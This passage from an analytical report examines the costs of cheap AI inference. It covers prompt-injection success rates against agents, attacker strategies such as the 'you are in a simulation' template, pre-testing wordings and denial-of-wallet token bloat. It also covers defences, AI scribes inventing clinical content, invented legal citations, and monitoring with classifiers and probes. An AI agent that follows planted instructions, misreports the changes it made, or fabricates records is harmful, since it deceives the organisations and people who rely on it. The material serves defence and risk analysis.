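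The results also depend heavily on the attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's 2026 tests, with the models' reasoning turned on. The safeguards are filters that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser tests, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting and model | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken despite safeguards |
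|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (July) | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 (July) | 10 | 3.7% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 (September) | 10 | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Computer screen, Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1, older attacker | 200 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

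The attacker in the coding tests is an AI tool that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. Gray Swan trained an older version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against new ones, so part of the new models' apparent improvement may come from outdated attacks. When Gray Swan trained the tool for longer and on more varied attacks, the tool's success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards rose from 2.7% to 90.9%. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practises on the test scenarios, but a criminal who can rent the target's model gets some of the same practice.

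The zeros in the browser tests are encouraging, but no successes in 1,100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.27%. At that rate, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile pages succeeded. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

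When the stronger tool attacked Fable 5.1, it succeeded only when Anthropic's filter for dangerous cyber requests had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. A company that sends easy work to a cheaper model could create the same weakness, since a hostile email can look like easy work.

### One attack, many targets

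The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and the test results show that they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack broke through the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it works through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, although the formula gives nearly 100% after 30.

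A simple explanation is that some situations are much safer than others. If 37% of situations were immune and each attempt in the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates for Opus 4.5 would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match the measured rates. The formula therefore exaggerates what an attacker gains by repeatedly trying the same target.

When attacks on many targets tend to succeed or fail together, a disaster can become more likely even if the average number of victims stays the same. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and an attacker sends each of them the same email, which has a 0.01% chance of working on any one of them. The average is one victim, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim and almost no chance of more than a handful. If the email works either everywhere or nowhere, there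 is a 99.99% chance of no victims and a 0.01% chance of 10,000.

Real attacks are somewhere in between. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so an attacker cannot simply practise on a weak, cheap model and then attack a strong one.

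Attackers can also test an email before they send it. If one wording in 1,000 works, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to find it. At 20,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per attempt, those attempts cost about $2.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $200 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the competition, attacks on the more robust models worked again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them. The tested email's success rate at the companies that receive it is therefore closer to one in two than to one in 1,000.

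Making the model ten times harder to fool raises the cost of this search on Astra from $200 to $2,000, and a tenfold fall in its token price brings it back to $200. The attacker also needs to search only once, however many companies they then target. Model providers may notice a customer who submits thousands of injections, but nobody can watch an attacker who practises on a downloaded model that the targets also use.

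### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Attackers can keep trying wordings until one works, so Dziemian and colleagues recommend defences that don't depend on the model detecting an attack. These defences restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

The electricity company could take away the tool's permission to change records. The tool would then summarise each request, and a clerk would make the change. A hostile email could still produce a misleading summary, but it could redirect a refund only if the summary fooled the clerk.

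A less drastic design separates reading from acting. One model reads the email and can only fill in a form with a new address and a request type from a fixed list. A program that never sees the email then carries out the request. If changing a bank account isn't on the list, the extra line in the fraudster's email can't cause that change. This limits the damage, but the fraudster may still get a wrong address onto the form.

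The company could also leave the tool's permissions alone and have a person confirm any change to bank details. The person must see the actual change, with the old and new account numbers, because a hijacked agent may describe it falsely. Confirmation also works badly when there are too many requests, because a clerk who approves 200 legitimate changes a day will probably stop reading them.

The competition did not measure what these designs cost. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a company that receives 100,000 emails a year, uses GPT-6 Luna and pays clerks $30 an hour. It assumes the form doubles the number of tokens.

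| Design | Computation per year | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|
| The tool acts on every email alone | $250 | $0 |
| A clerk makes all 20,000 changes, at 2 minutes each | $250 | $20,000 |
| Form, with a clerk handling 5,000 requests that don't fit it, at 5 minutes each | $500 | $12,500 |
| A clerk confirms 2,000 changes to bank details, at 3 minutes each | $250 | $3,000 |

Extra tokens are the smallest part of the cost and will get cheaper, but staff time won't, and saving it was the reason for buying the tool. Requiring confirmation for only the most harmful changes is the cheapest of these protections, but it leaves all other changes unprotected, including changes to the customer's address. A thief who wants a replacement bank card or a new phone may find the address more useful than the refund.

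The same choice is harder for a security team. If its alert-handling agent can't close alerts, an attacker can't get the agent to close the one about their own break-in, but people then have to close 10,000 alerts a day. The team could let the agent close minor alerts and send anything involving passwords or administrator accounts to an analyst. The rule for sorting alerts has to use facts from the system's own logs, since an attacker can influence the agent's severity ratings.

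### Running up the bill

An attacker can also harm an agent's owner by making the agent use more tokens. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls such attacks "denial of wallet". They are hard to notice because the agent still finishes its task.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious version of an online tool that agents call for information. Its replies caused the agent to make a long series of unnecessary calls before reaching the right answer. Some tasks used more than 60,000 tokens, and the cost of a single query rose by a factor of up to 658.

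*SkillBloat* (2026) describes an attack through "skills", files of instructions that programmers add to coding agents. With the best attack found for each task, rewriting these files increased token use by an average of 5 to 10 times, with a maximum of 76 times. In one very simple task, the cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would pay $54,100 a day instead of $2,100.

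The attacker gains nothing directly, so this attack suits a saboteur or an extortionist better than an ordinary thief. Falling token prices also reduce the damage per task. At a tenth of the price, the $5.41 task costs 54 cents. The harm is a multiple of what the company spends on tokens, so the total at risk grows only if that spending does, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1.

The obvious defence is a spending limit. In the *SkillBloat* experiments, capping the length of the agent's output reduced the extra cost but sometimes stopped the agent from finishing its work. A limit on a security team's agent can even help an attacker. If the alert-handling agent stops once it has spent its daily budget, an intruder could trigger a few hundred expensive alerts in the morning and break in that afternoon.

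## Errors when everything is scored and summarised

Most of the emails, files and payments that models process come from honest people, and models still get some of them wrong. The error exposure is, as before, the number of decisions times the error rate times the harm per error.

Suppose a housing office checks 10,000 applications a year by hand and gets 3% of them wrong, which makes 300 mistakes. With a model, it checks 100,000 a year and gets 1% wrong, which makes 1,000 mistakes, although each applicant is only a third as likely to suffer one. The number of mistakes stays level only if the error rate falls by the same factor as the volume rises.

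Total harm can fall even when the number of mistakes rises, because some mistakes do less harm than others. If a mistake in one of the original applications costs the applicant $1,000 on average, the office used to cause $300,000 of harm a year. If the 90,000 extra applications are simple ones, where a mistake costs $200, the new total is $280,000, even though the office makes more than three times as many mistakes.

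### Why most fraud flags are wrong

Suppose 0.1% of the ten million daily card payments in the earlier bank example are fraudulent, and the model catches 95% of the fraud but wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. Each day it would flag 9,500 fraudulent payments and 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

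where b is the base rate (the share of payments that really are fraudulent), d is the share of fraud the model catches, and f is the share of honest payments it wrongly flags. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to detect intrusions does. The bank's numbers show why. A model that caught all the fraud would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while one with a tenth of the false alarms would raise it to 49%.

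Real card fraud is rarer than in this example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), puts the rate at about 0.015% of card payments by number. The table applies both base rates to the bank's ten million payments.

| Fraudulent share | Honest payments wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
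|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.015% | 1% | 1,425 | 99,985 | 1.4% |
| 0.015% | 0.1% | 1,425 | 9,999 | 12.5% |

At the European rate, the model must wrongly flag no more than one honest payment in 7,000 for at least half of its flags to be right.

Cheap inference can also lower the base rate of fraud among the payments a model checks. When each check is expensive, a bank has reason to check only the riskiest payments. Suppose the riskiest 5% contain half of the fraud. At the European base rate and with 1% false alarms, checking only those payments produces about 712 correct flags and 5,000 false ones. Checking the other 95% as well doubles the fraud caught but multiplies the false alarms by 20. Only one in 134 of the extra flags is correct.

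### What fraud systems achieve

Banks already struggle with false alarms. FIS, which supplies banks with technology, says in American Banker's *Inside FIS' use of AI to weed out false-positive card fraud alerts* that sorting card-fraud alerts is a growing burden for its customers.

One solution is to cap false alarms and accept whatever share of fraud the model can catch within that limit. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a model designed to wrongly flag no more than about 0.15% of honest payments. On 118,108 test payments, it caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 honest payments. About 86% of its flags were right, but it missed 72% of the fraud. The developers accept this because a customer may leave if the bank wrongly refuses a payment, which can cost the bank more than a single fraud.

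The 86% figure depends on the test data, in which 3.4% of payments were fraudulent, more than 200 times the European share. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the model would catch about 421 of the 1,500 frauds among ten million European payments and raise about 16,700 false alarms. Only 2.5% of its flags would be correct. The European average includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rarer, so a bank that used the model only for online payments would see a higher share of correct flags.

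Better models can both reduce false alarms and catch more crime. The Singaporean bank OCBC replaced fixed rules for finding money mules with a statistical model that weighs 280 features of each customer's behaviour. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, and the share that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. Because mules are scarce, catching more of them should hurt fraudsters more than most other improvements would.

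Cheap language models contributed little to OCBC's results, however. The statistical model chooses the accounts, and a language model only writes up the reasons for the analysts. The analysts read that write-up before deciding whether the alert is correct, so a persuasive one could raise the confirmation rate without improving accuracy. The figures also leave out mules that the statistical model scored too low to flag. That model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100.

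Other banks have reported smaller gains against money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a research review, cites a 2020 test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Much of the industry started from a poor baseline. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), alerts from fixed rules rarely lead to a report of suspicious activity, but analysts must still review and document each one.

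*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested language models on payment fraud and found that, in three model families, the newer release caught less fraud than its predecessor, by number and by value. General improvements in AI may therefore not improve performance on a particular task, and a bank that upgrades automatically could let more fraud through.

### Omissions and inventions in medical notes

Medicine has the best measurements of errors in summaries because many doctors now use "AI scribes", which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used one for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the rated drafts left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained something invented. In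 5.3%, the doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start taking aspirin.

At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error before the doctors edited them. The doctors had volunteered for the trial and rated notes from their own appointments, so other doctors might have found more or fewer errors. The trial also had no human-written notes for comparison.

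In an Ontario audit, testers played two simulated appointments to 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase (Ars Technica, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). Every product made at least one mistake. Nine invented information such as referrals or test orders, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that more than half recorded incorrect medical information and 30% left something out.

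These are percentages of products, so they look worse than percentages of notes would. If every product invented something in 26% of its notes, about nine in 20 products would do so at least once in two notes. A rate of 26% is still more than twice the rate at UC Davis, but it rests on about 40 notes. Doctors also objected that they are expected to correct the drafts and that the tests dated from 2024, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals.

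Small models can be much less reliable. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found fabrication rates of 23% to 25% for four small models that processed reports on stroke treatment. Most of the fabrications gave the wrong side for a blood vessel or misnamed the vessel that doctors had reopened.

As prices fall, organisations can afford more accurate models as well as more summaries. For the office that summarises 100,000 files a year, using a flagship instead of a small model adds just under $20,000 to the annual bill. If the flagship cut the rate of serious mistakes from 2% to 1%, it would prevent 1,000 mistakes a year at about $20 each. Few organisations know how many mistakes a better model would prevent in their own files, so they may choose the cheaper one because price is the only figure they have to compare.

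### Comparisons with human writers

In a study at the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on five standardised appointments. The human notes scored higher on all five, according to HealthDay (2026). The AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, UW Medicine (2026) reports. Some of the audio was difficult, with accents, background noise and speakers wearing masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

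A model did better than emergency doctors at a shorter task. When a patient arrives, these doctors write a one-sentence summary of the medical history and the reason for the visit. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), 21 emergency doctors rated 99 pairs of these sentences without knowing which the model had written. GPT-4o's sentences averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.40 for the original doctors', and also scored higher for completeness. The raters saw only the records available to the model, so they could not verify anything the original doctor had learned by talking to the patient and may have marked it as an error.

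The human writers' working conditions may explain much of the difference between these results, since a model that does worse than careful writers may still outperform hurried ones. Those in the veterans' study worked from recordings, presumably without patients waiting. The emergency doctors wrote their sentences during ordinary shifts, and Golchini and colleagues cite research in which such doctors were interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour.

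*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference at a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries. GPT-4o's were as accurate as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The reviewers found no invented information, but without the full medical records they could have noticed only inventions that looked implausible.

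### Invented citations in court

Unlike most organisations, courts publish many of their mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that don't exist. It normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material.

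Willison (2025) recorded 116 cases on 25 May 2025. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reported more than 1,400 by the following spring, and by 23 November 2026 there were 2,334. The total grew 20-fold in 18 months, but part of the early growth came from finding older cases, because Charlotin began collecting them only in April 2025.

The quarterly figures are more informative. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives these counts for 2026:

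| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

The fourth quarter was on course for about 200 cases, although Charlotin may add more as he finds them. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers were probably using AI more over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use did grow, the rate of invented citations must have fallen faster than use rose, as it must for error exposure to shrink.

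Some of the decline may be only in errors that are easy to spot. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real case to discover that a lawyer has misquoted it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court that said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering also make mistakes, with error rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

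Lawyers have also not improved as clearly as the total suggests. In Charlotin's database, Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions that involved a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

Even so, known cases are rare. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 US cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because courts and opponents miss some false citations. Charlotin also considers the number of cases small.

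### The same mistake everywhere

When many organisations use the same model, its mistakes tend to affect the same people. Suppose a city has five banks and a million honest residents, and each bank wrongly rejects 1% of them as likely money launderers. If the banks' mistakes are independent, about 49,000 people are rejected at least once, but almost nobody is rejected by all five. If all the banks use the same model and data, the same 10,000 people cannot open an account at any of the five. Both cases produce 50,000 wrong rejections, but the second probably does much more harm.

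Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judges would. Many equally accurate models often disagree about individual people, so someone rejected by one might be accepted by another.

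Correlated errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model were wrong on the same forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was about 0.68, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is

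N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

so ten copies are worth about 1.4 forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

The same correlation would be costly for the office that summarises 100,000 files. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 2% of files, and the office runs it twice and has someone read every file where the two summaries disagree. At worst, every file with a mistake in both summaries escapes. The chance that both are wrong is

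p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of one summary. If the errors were independent, 40 such files would get through. With a correlation of 0.68, about 1,370 would, compared with 2,000 if the office ran the model once. A second run therefore removes only about a third of the mistakes, although the correlation for summaries could differ from the one for forecasts.

Human checkers also make correlated mistakes, because some files confuse everyone. Jo's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how independent judges are assumed to behave, and on which models and questions are compared. If two clerks would both misread an illegible form, it is unfair to blame monoculture when two models misread it too. Models should be compared with the clerks or models that the organisation could realistically use instead.

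### Checking less as models improve

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a doctor checks notes written by a model. The model makes mistakes in 4% of the notes and the doctor catches 80% of them, so 0.8% of the notes still contain a mistake. A new model makes mistakes in 1% of the notes, but the doctor now reads quickly and catches only 20% of them, so the final error rate is still 0.8%.

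Careful checking also becomes less rewarding as mistakes become rarer. If a doctor takes two minutes to check a note and one note in 25 contains a mistake, she finds one every 50 minutes. If one in 500 does, finding a mistake takes almost 17 hours, and few people would keep reading as carefully for that long.

The data from UC Davis are consistent with weak checking but do not prove it. The average share of words that each doctor changed in their drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 143 of 960 notes went into the record unedited. But doctors gave 68% of the rated drafts full marks, so most of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time, since a rise could be an early sign that doctors are paying less attention. A hospital could learn more by planting known errors in test notes and counting how many its doctors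 catch.

Some people fail to check even after a warning. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court punished a lawyer who had cited an invented case, promised not to do it again, and then cited more invented cases in the next sentence.

How easily people notice a mistake also depends on what it looks like. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for "plant care", which any reader would notice. The same scribe added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a heart specialist's note after a patient had talked about cancer treatment. A hurried doctor could easily sign that note because the sentence looks normal in a medical file.

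### What the model replaced

The number of mistakes a model makes is weak evidence of whether it has made things worse. In the file-summarising office, the figure of 80 serious mistakes by staff covers only the hardest 2,000 files. Someone may have decided the other 98,000 cases too, perhaps after a glance at the form. If 5% of those decisions were seriously wrong, there were 4,980 serious mistakes in total under the old process, and the model's 2,000 are a large improvement. If mistakes do equal harm in every file, the office is better off with the model if more than about 2% of the unread cases used to go seriously wrong.

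The Dutch hospital study shows how a comparison can leave such cases out. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients during the week of the study, but only 300 had a finished, doctor-written letter that the researchers could use. Some of the others presumably got theirs later, but a family doctor who has to treat a patient in the meantime may have no summary other than the model's.

Existing human records also contain many mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rating summaries of simulated patient records found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters compared 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments. The AI's notes were slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83) but more thorough (4.56 against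 3.94). Both samples are small, but they suggest that people's omissions can outweigh a model's extra errors.

Hicks notes that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, and that such people often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. An invented citation can harm their case, but without AI some of them might have filed a worse argument or none.

An organisation can measure the old process's error rate only if it still has a record of that process. Before switching to a model, the office could ask experienced staff to review a random sample of 1,000 old cases, including those nobody had read closely. If they found serious mistakes in 50 of them, the true error rate would probably lie between about 4% and 6.5%, which is enough to show that a model with a 2% error rate would be an improvement.

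## Watching and restricting AI use

An organisation that uses models for everything has to keep watching what they do, to catch mistakes and misuse. AI companies have to do the same for all their customers. Cheaper inference affects the automated and human parts of this monitoring very differently.

### Machine checking and human review

Suppose customers make a million calls a day to a company's model, where a call is one request and its reply and uses 2,000 tokens. A second model, the monitor, reads every call at $0.10 per million tokens. It flags 0.1% of them, and a person earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged call. The table shows what happens if the number of calls grows tenfold while the price per token falls to a tenth.

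| | One million calls a day | Ten million calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the monitor reads | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Monitor's bill per day | $200 | $200 |
| Flagged calls per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | 21 | 208 |
| Reviewers' pay per day | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The monitor's bill is the number of tokens it reads times their price, so a tenfold rise in one cancels a tenfold fall in the other. The number of reviewers is

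calls per day × share flagged × minutes per flag ÷ 480

where 480 is the number of minutes in a working day. The price of tokens doesn't appear in this formula. If use responds less strongly to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, the monitor's bill falls to $63 a day, but the company still needs 66 reviewers.

To manage ten million calls with 21 reviewers, the company has to cut the share of calls it flags to 0.01%. A more accurate monitor might do this by raising fewer false alarms, which make up most flags when misuse is rare. The company could also save staff time by flagging only the most suspicious calls, or by having people read a random tenth of the flags, but either would let more misuse through.

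Monitoring agents takes even more reviewers. If an agent takes 50 actions per task and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, a million tasks a day produce 50,000 false flags a day. Reviewing them all would take more than 1,000 people. Some monitoring also fails because it doesn't cover everything. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in a leading AI company's monitoring of its own agents, and the company then widened its coverage.

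### Cheap checks first

A company doesn't have to run its best monitor on every call. It can screen everything with a cheap classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) and send only the suspicious calls to a more accurate and expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁ per call, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share e of calls, then

average cost per call = c₁ + e·c₂

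In one system that Anthropic tested, a cheap classifier screened every call and sent about 10% of them to an expensive classifier, which cost about three times as much to run. The average cost was therefore about 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on every call. The cheap classifier accounted for 77% of the total, so making it cheaper was the best way to save more.

The second check, which uses more computation, can't catch misuse that the first one misses. If the first check catches 99% of misuse and the second recognises 95% of the misuse it receives, together they catch about 94%. Designers therefore make the first check oversensitive. A false alarm at that stage uses a little computation and doesn't bother the customer.

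Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the extra computation and refusals that such checks cause. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on examples that a model generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model refused 14% of attempts to get around its safeguards without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for inference and raised the share of live traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. On a million calls a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals, nearly all of them presumably of harmless requests.

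*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. Its first check is a "probe", a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. For one open-weight model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 1/20,000 of the computation of a small separate classifier. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

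Out of a million calls a day, the probe would pass on 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If people spent ten minutes reviewing each call the probe passed on, the company would need about 1,150 reviewers. Reviewing only the refusals would take ten reviewers.

The paper also compares the designs that led to this system. Here, a method counts as a weakness if it got detailed answers to most of the testers' forbidden questions.

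| Design | Computation, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses per million test attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: requests and replies checked separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

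The saving in computation is large and adds to any saving from falling token prices. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic's announcement describes an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the version of the older system in this table had a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

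The evidence that the final system is also harder to defeat is thin, because it rests on testers finding one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

These results may not carry over to hacking. Few people legitimately need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, but a programmer checking their own code for flaws may send the same request as a thief. A classifier strict enough to block the thief will often block the programmer too.

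### Sorting security alerts

Security teams triage alerts, deciding which to close and which to investigate. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. They reviewed 87 studies of AI systems for triage and found that only a small subset had tested a system in real operations.

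The most informative independent test is in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), which replayed four days of records from a simulated company network during a staged attack. Agents based on GPT-4.1 received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst.

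The researchers tried five common ways of organising such an agent. All five closed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70%. Using more tokens didn't help. The simplest design used about 5,000 tokens per alert and did best overall, while the one that used the most, about 33,000, did worst.

The agents' records suggest why. When an agent's searches found nothing, the agent tended to take this as evidence that the alert was harmless, though it may just have searched in the wrong place. In such cases, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision also made results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

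Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision. Another looks for faults in the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. The system needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst, because nobody may look at a closed alert again. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

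Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test, far more than in practice. The system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, a team that receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of them from a real attack, would have to investigate about 118. At ten minutes per alert, that would take two or three analysts, compared with 208 to investigate all 10,000.

There is good reason to doubt the system would do so well elsewhere. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a rule that flagged every alert of those two types would have caught two more attack alerts than the new system, with no false alarms. In a somewhat reassuring second test, on 337 alerts from a different simulated attack, the system caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

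A smaller comparison shows how cheap tokens could save analysts' time. On 300 of the alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, but it raised five false alarms instead of one. The full system used 5.5 times as many tokens. For 10,000 alerts a day, the extra tokens would cost about $970 at the test's prices and save about $810 of analysts' time. If tokens were ten times cheaper, the extra checking would cost much less than it saved. However, the difference in false alarms was small enough to be due to chance.

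Triage can also go badly wrong when a model has too little information. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.59 million alerts from related data, combined into about 47,000 groups. The model had to choose a quarter of the groups for analysts to review. It received only the type of alert and a rough count, and it couldn't search for more evidence. It chose 6% of the groups related to attacks, while a random quarter would have included about 25% and ranking groups by their number of alerts found 42%.

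### Trials with working analysts

The largest live trial comes from Sophos, which monitors other companies' networks for a fee. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a statistical model that learns from analysts' past decisions. Over six months, it handled about 3.1 million alerts, closed 61% of them and wrongly closed 1.36% of those that mattered. Missing one alert does not necessarily mean missing an attack, because an investigation in the company's earlier data involved about five alerts on average. But the model will also tend to close the kinds of alerts that analysts wrongly ignored in the past.

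Closing 61% of alerts would cut the number of analysts the security team needs from 208 to 81. If the number of alerts doubles every year, the team will need 208 again after about 16 months. To keep up for longer, it has to keep improving its triage or raise fewer needless alerts.

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of an agent it sells, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 outside security analysts judge 25 emails each. Some worked alone, while others saw the agent's verdict and reasons. Bono then calculated that analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged as malicious would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. About 83% of that gain would come from skipping the other emails.

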